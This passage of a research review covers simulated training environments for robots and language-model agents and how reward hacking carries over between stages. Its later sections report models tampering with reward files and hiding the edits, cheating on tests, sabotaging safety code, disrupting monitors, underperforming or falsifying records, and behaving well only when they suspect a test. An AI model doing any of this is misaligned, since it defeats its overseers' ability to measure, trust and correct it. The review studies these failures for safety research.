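
Wei and colleagues replaced reality with a second simulator so they could control the differences between the two environments. Making the simulators look identical helped when their physics was the same but lowered the success rate when it differed. In the latter case, giving the policy a label identifying its simulator restored the success rate.

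Different physics can require different actions, but a policy that sees the same picture in both settings has to choose one response or switch between two. The Sokoban agent had this problem when it practiced with both painted and real yellow boxes. A label for the painted games would have let it learn when to push.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, describe the balance mathematically. For their type of policy, the weight that real examples have in choosing an action is

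w p_real / (w p_real + (1 − w) p_sim).

Here p_real and p_sim measure how well the real and simulated examples match what the robot currently sees and the action it is considering. Suppose 10% of training examples are real. If the policy represents the two settings identically and both match equally well, real examples get 10% of the weight. If it represents them so differently that p_sim is 0, real examples get all the weight and the simulated ones don't help. If p_sim is a hundredth of p_real, real examples get about 92% of the weight and simulated ones get about 8%.

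On a real robot, Lei and colleagues tried to improve the balance in two ways. They gave the policy a label for simulation or reality, and they used an extra training signal that pushed its internal representations of the two settings closer together. These averages, calculated from their results, cover three tasks and three mixing ratios:

| Training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Real data only | 28% |
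| Mixed data | 39% |
| Mixed data with a label | 40% |
| Mixed data with closer representations | 38% |
| Mixed data with both | 52% |

The two changes helped only in combination. A further adjustment made the policy rely less on the label when choosing actions and raised the average to 54%.

These results suggest that a policy can keep a simulator's quirks but use them only in simulation, rather than unlearn them. This works less well in situations that the real data doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues traced a policy's actions to the most similar training examples. On the real robot, most of these examples were real demonstrations, although the policy had trained on ten times as many simulated ones. The simulated examples filled in where real ones were missing, so a bad habit from the simulator would be most likely to appear there.

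The policies in these studies also learned by imitation, so the results may not hold for reinforcement learning, which Lei and colleagues leave to future work.

### Stages in order or all at once

Both studies compared mixing with the usual order for a curriculum, simulation first and real data afterward. Wei and colleagues found that mixing worked better, and that adding a final stage of only real data to a mixed policy brought no consistent benefit. Lei and colleagues got the same result on three tasks, apparently with a second simulator in place of the real robot:

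| Task | Simulation first, then target data | Both mixed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a nut onto a peg | 77% | 92.5% |
| Put a mug away | 21.5% | 49.5% |
| Hang up a mug | 22.5% | 26% |

Neither study tested why the ordered version did worse. The policies may have kept habits from the simulator, forgotten useful skills they learned there, or overfitted to the few target demonstrations. Forgetting is plausible, since Raj and colleagues' blur replay also worked by bringing back earlier material.

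More simulated data can't fully replace data from the target. In the experiments with two simulators, Wei and colleagues found that the error in predicted actions was roughly proportional to

N_sim^(−0.285) × N_target^(−0.587),

where N_sim and N_target are the numbers of demonstrations from each. Doubling the simulated demonstrations therefore cut the error by about 18%, and doubling those from the target cut it by about 33%. The success rate eventually stopped rising as the simulated data grew.

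### Using a simple world only to plan the lessons

A designer can also use a stand-in environment without training the final policy in it. In ACuTE, Shukla and colleagues used a grid world to choose a sequence of lessons for a simulated robot that had to collect wood and stone and make an axe. Trying many curricula in the full simulator would have taken too long.

The search began with 20 random first lessons. The program kept the four that an agent learned fastest, tried 20 possible next lessons after each, and again kept the best four, until it had a curriculum of four stages ending in the full task. It then translated each lesson into the full simulator with a simple formula for every setting:

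setting in full simulator = a × setting in grid world + b.

The settings included the size of the area, the number of trees and rocks, and the materials the robot already had. The robot then learned the translated lessons in order, moving on from each once it succeeded in 85% of recent attempts.

It reached the target performance about 54 million steps sooner than a robot trained only on the full task, and 35 million steps sooner than one trained with a method that reused knowledge learned in the grid world itself. The two methods also differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the order of the training stages can help more than the habits learned in the grid world.

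Shukla and colleagues then added fires that ended an attempt if the robot touched them. Without a curriculum, the robot failed to learn this version in 100 million steps, but the curriculum from the grid world still worked. The curriculum also worked when they added random errors to the translated settings, although the robot took longer to learn the early lessons for the version with fires. A poor translation therefore seems mainly to slow learning.

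The robot could still learn a shortcut from the easier lessons in the full simulator. Those lessons gave 50 points for each useful tree or rock the robot broke, while the final task gave points only for the finished axe and subtracted one for every other step. The early lessons were therefore stand-ins too, with realistic movement but different rewards. The final policy completed the task on a real robot without further training, but Shukla and colleagues did not test whether it kept any habits learned from the 50-point bonus.

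## Simulated tools and users in training language-model agents

A language-model agent might answer customers' messages, change their bookings and issue refunds. Training it on a real company's systems would be slow and expensive, expose private data, and risk mistakes that are hard to undo, so researchers train such agents on simulated systems. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes environments that follow written code from those in which a neural network generates the responses. That network is often a second language model, which reads a description of a tool and makes up what the tool would return.

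Several parts of the environment can be imitations. A mock tool accepts the same commands as a real one but has no effect on the real system. A database can contain invented customers and orders. A simulated user is a language model playing the customer.

Mock tools, invented records and simulated users all replace part of the real environment. A reduced-fidelity stage would keep the real booking system but show the agent less of its output, for example by trimming a long web page, and the real system would still determine whether the flight had changed. With a mock tool, a programmer's code or output a language model generates determines that. Invented records change the objects the agent deals with, and simulated users change how people respond to it. Of the four channels, transitions nearly always differ from the target task, and reward often does too. The degree varies, since code that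 copies a company's rules is much closer to the target than a language model's improvised output.

### One training episode

In *Simia-RL*, a method from Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, a single language model can play the tools and the customer and also decide the reward. An imaginary episode at an airline shows where a false regularity could enter:

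1. The simulator receives the airline's rules, a list of tools and a sample conversation. If every customer in the samples has exactly one booking, the agent can learn to change the first booking it finds without asking which one the customer means.
2. The simulated customer asks for a later flight. If these customers always give every detail at once, the agent gets no practice in asking questions.
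3. The agent looks up the customer's account. In an example from the paper, the simulator had no such account to draw on, so it invented an email address, a date of birth, a credit card and a home at 123 Main St, New York. Invented records may be tidier than real ones, with nothing missing or out of date.
4. The agent searches for flights. A real tool might return only the first ten results. If the mock tool always returns the full list, the agent can learn to treat the first page as complete.
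5. The agent changes the booking, and the simulator reports success. If tools never fail in training, checking the booking afterward is wasted effort.
6. The language model reads the whole conversation and gives a reward of 1 or 0. It has no real booking to inspect, so an agent might earn the reward just by making the conversation look right, which is a form of reward hacking.

Training then compares several attempts at the same task. A common method, GRPO, scores attempt i as

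A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s,

where r_i is its reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

Suppose that in all 16 attempts the agent changes the first booking it finds. Every customer has only one booking, so this habit is equally common in the successes and the failures, and training on the scores does not discourage it.

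### When the simulation beat the real software

Li and colleagues compared simulated and real practice on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving programs such as Word, Excel, calendars and email. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 30,000 conversations that a language model had written based on 76 examples. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that needed one program, either in the real software or in a simulation run by OpenAI's o4-mini. The test tasks needed two or three programs.

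| Training | Tasks with two programs | Tasks with three programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| Invented conversations | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Invented conversations, then real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Invented conversations, then simulated software | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues attribute the simulation's advantage to its error messages. When an action failed, the real software returned a short, fixed message. In one case, the simulator instead returned an explanation that a calendar entry overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent adjusted its plan and earned the reward. Such hints give GRPO more successful attempts to learn from during training.

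This explanation rests on a single case. In the simulation, o4-mini also decided the reward, so a difference in grading could have contributed. The lead is also small: if the test sets had 51 and 55 tasks, which would fit the scores in the paper, it would be about two tasks in the first column and three in the second. The safer conclusion is that practice in the simulation was at least about as useful as practice in the real software.

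The agent's test scores suggest that it didn't come to depend much on the helpful messages. Unlike the imaginary airline's simulator, the OfficeBench simulator didn't have to invent everything, because its instructions included a place for the task's actual data.

On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, reinforcement learning in simulation added only 1.7 points to one model's average score and 2.7 to another's. Li and colleagues did not compare this with training in a real environment, because even the original benchmark uses simulated users.

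### How accurate the simulators are

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict the effects of a tool call. The 400 calls came from 167 environments written in code, so running the code gave the right answer. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the stored data, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's response and every change to the data.

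The models predicted the resulting data correctly 99% to 100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy was 36% to 72% for calls that changed one value and at most 4% for calls that changed five. It was sometimes higher for calls that changed more than five values, mostly when the changes followed a simple pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

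The tool's response often hid the error. When four of the models got the data wrong on calls that should have changed at least three values, their responses were still exactly right in 50% to 64% of cases. An agent would see "booking changed" and have no sign that the stored booking was wrong. If the simulator later showed the old booking, the agent might learn to repeat actions that had already worked.

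The test is partly unfair because some values depend on the exact time the code runs, which no model could predict. Such values appear in 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with at least three changes. But even if all those failures counted as correct, the six models with published figures would still be wrong on 58% to 70% of these calls.

Training also doesn't require an exact match. An agent can learn useful skills from an invented airline that doesn't match any real airline's records, as long as the simulator applies realistic rules consistently. Some of the errors break even this condition. In one case, an agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings. One model rejected them as duplicates submitted within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected ordinary latitudes, such as 38.75, as invalid. An agent trained on such responses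 could learn to avoid a correct action, and Cutler and colleagues considered this the more dangerous kind of simulator error.

Liu and colleagues didn't train any agents in these simulations, so their results don't show how much the errors matter. The results from Simia-RL suggest that agents can tolerate some of them. Newer models may also make fewer errors. Letting the same seven models reason before answering did improve their accuracy on calls that changed data, but only to between 19% and 25%.

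Simulators trained on one simple environment can do much better. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such simulators, reports single-step accuracy of about 99% in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Even at that accuracy, if errors were independent, about 26% of 30-step episodes would contain at least one error.

The simulator's accuracy can also fall during training. As the agent tries new things, it reaches situations new to the simulator, whose responses drift away from those of any real system. The agent may learn to reach such situations if the errors there earn it reward, much as Mouret and colleagues' search favored gaits whose performance the robot simulator overestimated. One remedy in the survey is to back the simulation with a database, so that every tool call has to read or change a stored record. Another is to restrict the form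 of the simulator's output.

General measures of accuracy can miss the errors that matter most. The survey describes simulated shopping pages that were nearly identical to the real ones but left out the product the agent was supposed to buy.

### Users who are too easy to please

Simulated users can teach bad habits even when the tools are accurate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real people with 31 language models playing the user on τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-Bench. The models created an "easy mode" in which agents succeeded more often than with real people. The models' feedback was uniformly positive, while people expressed dissatisfaction when it was deserved. The benchmark's automatic score was also a poor guide to how people rated the service.

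The study is about testing agents, but the same bias could affect training. If simulated users rated every attempt equally highly, every GRPO advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the ratings. If simulated users always cooperated, an agent that guessed what they wanted could do as well as one that asked.

Naous and colleagues trained a language model, UserLM-8b, on 384,000 real conversations to write more like a human user. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, agents' success rates fell sharply when UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user. A likely reason is that GPT-4o, like other assistants, learned to be helpful and clear, which many customers aren't.

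Designers can deliberately make simulated users more difficult. Sun and colleagues rewrote precise requests as vague ones, and the agent learned to ask clarifying questions only when it needed to. The vague requests distinguished guessing from asking because the two led to different results. Training with simulated users can also carry over to real ones. In the UserRL project, tests with people confirmed that the agents had improved.

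### From one text environment to another

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested more directly what an agent carries over from one environment to another. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments, then tested them in the other four. The environments were ALFWorld; WebShop, an imitation online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts items as in the video game Minecraft; and BabyAI, a simple grid world with tasks such as going to a red ball.

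Scores in unfamiliar environments rose in 28 of the 40 combinations and fell in 12. The average gain was only about 3 points, far less than the gains in the training environments. BabyAI had the most uneven effects:

| Test environment | 3-billion model: before | After BabyAI training | 7-billion model: before | After BabyAI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 61.8 | 86.6 | 67.0 | 88.8 |
| WebShop | 15.3 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 10.3 |
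| SearchQA | 23.7 | 22.6 | 31.2 | 29.4 |
| TextCraft | 14.5 | 16.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| ALFWorld | 13.2 | 4.5 | 26.6 | 28.1 |

Of the environments, only BabyAI lists the valid actions at every turn. Xi and colleagues think the larger model came to depend on the list and then failed without it in WebShop. This would be a clear case of a lasting shortcut, but they didn't test their explanation by training agents without the list. It also fits the table poorly, since the larger model improved in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which also lack the list, and the smaller model improved in WebShop. The agents may instead have learned a strategy that suits BabyAI's short tasks, such as acting on the first suitable object they see.

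Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. In the second environment, these agents generally did as well as agents trained only there, or better. Training first in a different environment therefore did little lasting harm to performance on the final task, at least as measured by the average score.

The harm appeared in environments that were not used in either stage. An agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but after further training in BabyAI it scored 23.0. The order of training also mattered. Agents that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than agents that trained in the reverse order. This suggests that a crude stand-in does less harm early in a curriculum than at the end.

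Choosing easier tasks without changing the environment worked much more reliably. The larger model's score on WebShop's hard tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5 after it trained only on the easy ones. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones beat training on a random mixture in seven of ten comparisons. The easy tasks kept the same tools, rules and scoring as the hard ones, so the method is closer to Bengio and colleagues' original idea of a curriculum than to a stand-in stage.

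### Whether realism explains the transfer

More realistic environments might transfer better than crude ones. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* about Corecraft, a simulation of customer support at a fictional seller of computer parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 invented records, such as customers, orders and warranties. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks. A language model graded the agent's final answers against checklists written by experts.

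| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench, retail tasks | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Tool Decathlon, long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL, several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL, single tool calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The improvement on outside tests shows that the agent learned more than Corecraft's quirks. But it doesn't show that realism was the cause, because Mehta and colleagues didn't train the same model in a simpler version of Corecraft, a comparison they list as future work. All six authors work at Surge AI, which built Corecraft, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Corecraft also differs from simpler environments in the variety of its tasks and the detail of its grading, and either could explain the gains. Much simpler environments can produce large gains too. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop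 score of the larger of Xi and colleagues' models by 18.5 points.

Realism could still help by keeping situations that a simple imitation would leave out. Corecraft's search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. When asked for all of a product's November orders, GPT-5.2 received exactly ten, going back only to November 18, and treated them as the complete list. A mock tool that always returned everything would reward that mistake, while Corecraft penalizes it. But Corecraft is also a simulation, with a fictional company and invented records. If the limit on search results is what helped, a designer could add it to a much simpler simulation.

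Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that agents transferred better from environments that gave them more information to process at each step and required harder planning, and that realism was not the main factor. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters in one of four environments and tested it in the others. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared the model better for SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, than ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's tasks look much more like laboratory work. By their measure, ALFWorld's descriptions contained about half as much information as Sokoban's.

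Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, so Liu and colleagues tested part of it directly. They added small amounts of irrelevant text to what the agent saw, without changing the task. This consistently improved performance in other environments, probably because the agent had to learn to pick out what mattered. Adding irrelevant text is the reverse of lowering fidelity, so an early stage that removes all the clutter from a web page might teach an agent to trust whatever text it sees. They didn't test whether restoring the clutter later would correct this.

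## Whether gaming easy tasks carries over in language models

Most of the shortcuts described so far depend on a feature of the practice environment, such as walls that let an agent slide or tools that never fail, and stop working once that feature changes. A language model can also learn a more general habit from an easy stage, which is to satisfy whatever grades it. Later stages have graders too, so this habit could keep being rewarded throughout a curriculum.

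*Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured instead of doing the task. A stage with an easily fooled grader is a stand-in even if its tools and data are real, because it rewards behavior the designer doesn't want in the target task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that individual hacks are instances of a general strategy of looking for ways to satisfy the grader that are easier than doing the task. If they are right, a model that learns to game an easy stage should also game quite different ones, whereas if models learn only separate tricks, the gaming should carry over only to similar tasks.

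### A curriculum of worsening behavior

Anthropic tested this with a curriculum in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). Every stage gave the model a way to cheat, and the cheating became more serious as training went on. In the first stage, the model earned reward for echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. The researchers used the last environment only for testing, not training. There, the model had access to what looked like its own training code, including a file that computed its reward.

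Models that had learned to flatter users also altered checklists without being trained on that task, and models that had learned to alter checklists sometimes edited the reward file. After the full curriculum, the model edited the file in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and in seven trials it also hid the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the file in 100,000 trials.

Anthropic then trained the flattery away, which greatly reduced tampering with the reward file but did not eliminate it. Like the gaming, the correction carried over to an environment the model had never trained in. Adding training for harmless behavior to the curriculum made no significant difference.

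Tampering at a rate of 1 in 730 would matter more if the model had been trained in the last environment, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. In 1,000 attempts, the model would have about a 75% chance of tampering at least once.

Critics who read the transcripts objected that the last environment was too strange to show much. The user asked only how many training episodes had run, and no file contained the answer. The file that was supposed to compute the reward always returned −10, which would make it useless in a real training system. In many transcripts, the model decided that the file was broken, tried to repair it and told the user so. One critic read 25 of the transcripts and saw a bad motive in 14.

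One of the researchers replied that when the user has asked only for a number, editing a reward file and its safeguards is objectionable whatever the motive. They had chosen the constant reward because it was easy for Claude 2-era models to reason about. But the researcher accepted that the environment was artificial and that the paper should have said some of the tampering looked benign.

Even half of the 45 cases would be a clear increase over none in 100,000, so something did carry over, but it is less clear what. A curriculum that rewards a model for altering a checklist may make it more likely to edit files in general, which is different from making it more likely to act to increase its reward.

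### From one kind of gaming to another

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler first environment in *Countdown-Code*, where the model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target. The model can also edit the files that state the problem and check the answer, so it can earn the reward without solving anything. The arithmetic is easy to verify, so the researchers could count hacks exactly, defined as attempts that passed the check without solving the original problem.

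Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. Khalifa and colleagues then added an earlier stage in which models imitated about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks. The models still hardly ever hacked after this stage, so a check at that point would have found almost nothing wrong. But several began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%. When the researchers removed the hacks from the first stage, a model that had been among the worst hackers never started hacking.

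They also tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% in one model and from 3% to 38% in another. In the third, it was 3% after the imitation stage and 17% after reinforcement learning. The models had mostly tampered with the check in the number game, but on HumanEval they wrote answers that fitted only the visible tests. This suggests that they had learned more than a single memorized trick, though both tasks involve short programs and automatic tests. Another language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

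Penalizing tampering when training on the number game lowered the second model's tampering rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. As in Anthropic's experiment, a correction in the simple environment only partly carried over.

Flattery and cheating on programming tests have less in common. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on one and tested them on the other. Learning to cheat on programming tests raised the rate of flattering answers from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded flattery. Learning to flatter raised the rate of cheating from 4.2% to 28.3%.

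These models had an unusually strong incentive to game the grader, because their training rewarded them for exploiting it while evading a detector. The detectors' scores are also some evidence against a single underlying habit. Detectors trained on flattery and tested on needlessly long answers, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 when the detectors were either trained or tested on programming. But the detectors read the internal activity of the grader, not that of the model gaming it, so the scores show only that the grader processes the exploits differently.

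Carry-over also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar exploits more often whether or not the researchers asked them to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked. The Qwen models that Khalifa and colleagues tested on HumanEval cheated without being asked, but they had gone through reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning.

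Making a practice stage more realistic does not prevent gaming from carrying over if the stage still has loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models learned to find exploits in systems of regulation. The best version trained on realistic historical regulations later found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in invented systems than models trained directly on those systems. Picking the best of several versions inflates the result, but it suggests that a realistic stage can teach gaming at least as well as an artificial one.

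### Whether gaming leads to other misconduct

More seriously, a model that learns to cheat on tests might also become deceptive or destructive in situations unrelated to tests. Anthropic reported this in November 2025 in a study of models that learned to hack the programming environments it uses to train its products. According to Khalifa and colleagues, the models later pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code.

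Three researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom, tried to reproduce the result with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, models first read about 70,000 artificial documents that described ways of hacking. They then learned to follow instructions, and finally practiced on programming problems with exploitable checks. Both Olmo models learned to hack, while both GPT-OSS models failed to do so unless the prompt also described the hacks. Results for the two Olmo models, each trained twice, were as follows:

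| Model | Overall misconduct score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The wider misconduct was much less consistent than the hacking. Most of the increase came from the test about framing a colleague, on which two runs of the same model could differ by 26 points. Hacking can't account for all of the misconduct. Reading the documents raised two models' misconduct scores before they had practiced on any problem, which had not happened in Anthropic's study. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on the same problems with the hacks disabled also misbehaved slightly more than before.

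So the evidence that gaming leads to more gaming is stronger than the evidence that it leads to general misconduct. Anthropic's models and training environments are private, and either could explain why its results were more dramatic.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

If hacking carries over between tasks, the order of the tasks may affect how fast it spreads. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator called SimHack to predict this before training. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks. A model's hacking rate before training was a poor predictor of onset. Similarly, the models in *Countdown-Code* showed little sign of hacking just before they began to hack.

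SimHack does not simulate the network itself. For each training problem, it keeps track of the probabilities that the model will solve it honestly, hack it or do something else. At each step it draws a batch of imaginary attempts, B_t, and updates the table of probabilities, S_t:

S_{t+1} ∝ α(B_t) ⊙ S_t + β(B_t).

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry in one table multiplies the matching entry in the other. The term α strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has, and β adds new ones. Both let a hack on one problem change the model's behavior on others, so the simulator includes carry-over and estimates its size from real training runs. (The working version applies the update to a transformed form of the probabilities.)

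Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a small model, then used it to predict the onset in a model about seven times larger. The typical error was 11.3%. Predictions from five real runs of the larger model were off by 23.5%, probably because onset varies so much from run to run that five are too few.

They then compared eight curricula for programming problems. Four were simple baselines: a random order, the most hackable problems first, the most hackable last, and the easiest first. The researchers designed the other four by hand and picked them because SimHack predicted a late onset. The rank correlation between predicted and real onset was 0.79. This measure is

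ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of curricula and d is the difference between a curriculum's predicted and real rank. A value of 1 means that the two orders match exactly. With only eight curricula, the estimate is rough, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96.

The four chosen curricula took 96.6% more steps on average than the baselines to reach the onset of hacking. One baseline put the most hackable problems first, which may have made the delay look larger. The chosen curricula also produced slightly more honest solutions before onset. They delayed hacking but did not prevent it, and Deng and colleagues did not test whether the models hacked elsewhere afterward.

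The usual curriculum order, with easy problems first, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where honest solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. This effect can be strong under the GRPO scoring described earlier. If a model solves an easy problem honestly in eight of 16 attempts and hacks it in one, the hack and each honest solution score about 0.9. If a hack is the only success in 16 attempts at a hard problem, it scores about 3.9, and training has no honest solution to strengthen.

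*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found more hacking on harder tasks, in most of the five models and the games it tested. When models kept a memory from one game to the next, hacking tended to recur once it had started. An easy stage with a flawed grader may therefore produce little hacking but still leave the model to face the hard problems all at once.

### Models that reason about the grader

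Some models now reason explicitly about how a task might be graded. A March 2026 OpenAI study of this behavior calls it *metagaming*, or reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario itself. For example, a model with a programming task may reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer.

The study follows o3, a reasoning model, through part of its training, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of cases in which o3 remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no environments of that kind. Broader reasoning about grading and oversight also became more common on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because it also occurred in tests where the length hardly changed.

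Later training had very different effects from one test to another:

| Test | Reasoning about oversight, before safety training | In the released model | Misconduct, before safety training | In the released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Incentive to underperform | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Incentive to falsify records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

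OpenAI could not yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row came from the model becoming honest for good reasons or from it no longer writing down its reasoning about oversight.

Reasoning about a grader need not mean obeying it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested obedience in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took two copies of a model and fine-tuned them on artificial documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that graders reward a certain programming style, f, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then asked both copies for ordinary programs and calculated

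grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the leadership prefers f.

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both the grader and the leadership would have a gap of 0, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

The gap tended to grow across versions of o3 saved during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the leadership, stayed near zero. Training on exploitable tasks could also widen it. In a GPT-OSS model that had learned to hack, the gap for one programming style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. A Kimi model with weaker hacking habits changed much less. These results are the most direct support for a general habit of pleasing the grader, since the programming styles had nothing to do with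 the hacks.

Beliefs about the grader also affected honesty in one test, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether a late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or task completion. An early version's behavior depended much less on that belief.

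A habit of doing whatever the grader rewards is hard to train away. If a later stage corrects the reward, the model can adapt to the new reward and keep the habit. It then behaves like an honest model as long as the grader is accurate and present. The two differ when the grader is wrong or absent, and training can't correct the model in those situations.

### Practice that looks like practice

A model that can recognize practice tasks may apply what it learns on them only to other practice tasks. Wei and colleagues found that robot policies could similarly tell simulated images from real ones and respond differently to each. In language models, this would limit how much gaming carries over to deployment, but it could also hide problems from anyone who tests the model in an artificial setting.

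The two imaginary models below show both effects. Each takes 95% of safety tests and 2% of real conversations to be artificial.

| Model | Gaming in settings it takes to be artificial | Gaming elsewhere | Rate in safety tests | Rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games only what looks like practice | 60% | 1% | 57% | 2% |
| Behaves well when it suspects a test | 1% | 20% | 2% | 20% |

The first model looks dangerous in tests but does little harm in use, while the second passes the tests but games one real task in five. A final training stage that looks artificial could make the first model safe, or it could produce the second by training the model to behave well only on tasks that look like tests.

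Most of the evidence for carry-over comes from settings that a model could recognize as artificial. In 2024, Anthropic told its models that they were in training, and HumanEval consists of well-known test problems. These experiments show that gaming carries over from one artificial setting to another, but they are weaker evidence that it carries over to deployment.

OpenAI also looked at real use, where reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled programming conversations by its own staff and, in a separate sample, about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. The models showed no awareness of being in deployment in any of the confirmed cases. These figures count only reasoning that the models wrote out, so they don't measure how often a belief about grading affected an answer.

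Reduced-fidelity stages could have the same problem. A web page trimmed to plain text follows the same rules as the original but looks very different, so a model could learn to treat the two versions differently. Nobody seems to have compared reduced-fidelity stages with stages that replace the environment in this respect.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a method that could help show whether the testing software or the task itself makes a model suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute took tasks from its staff's real use of a programming assistant and ran them inside its testing software. If a model can tell these copies from the originals, the difference must come from the software, and a designer may be able to fix it. More realistic software won't help if the task itself makes the model suspicious. Some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the dangers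 that researchers test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do.
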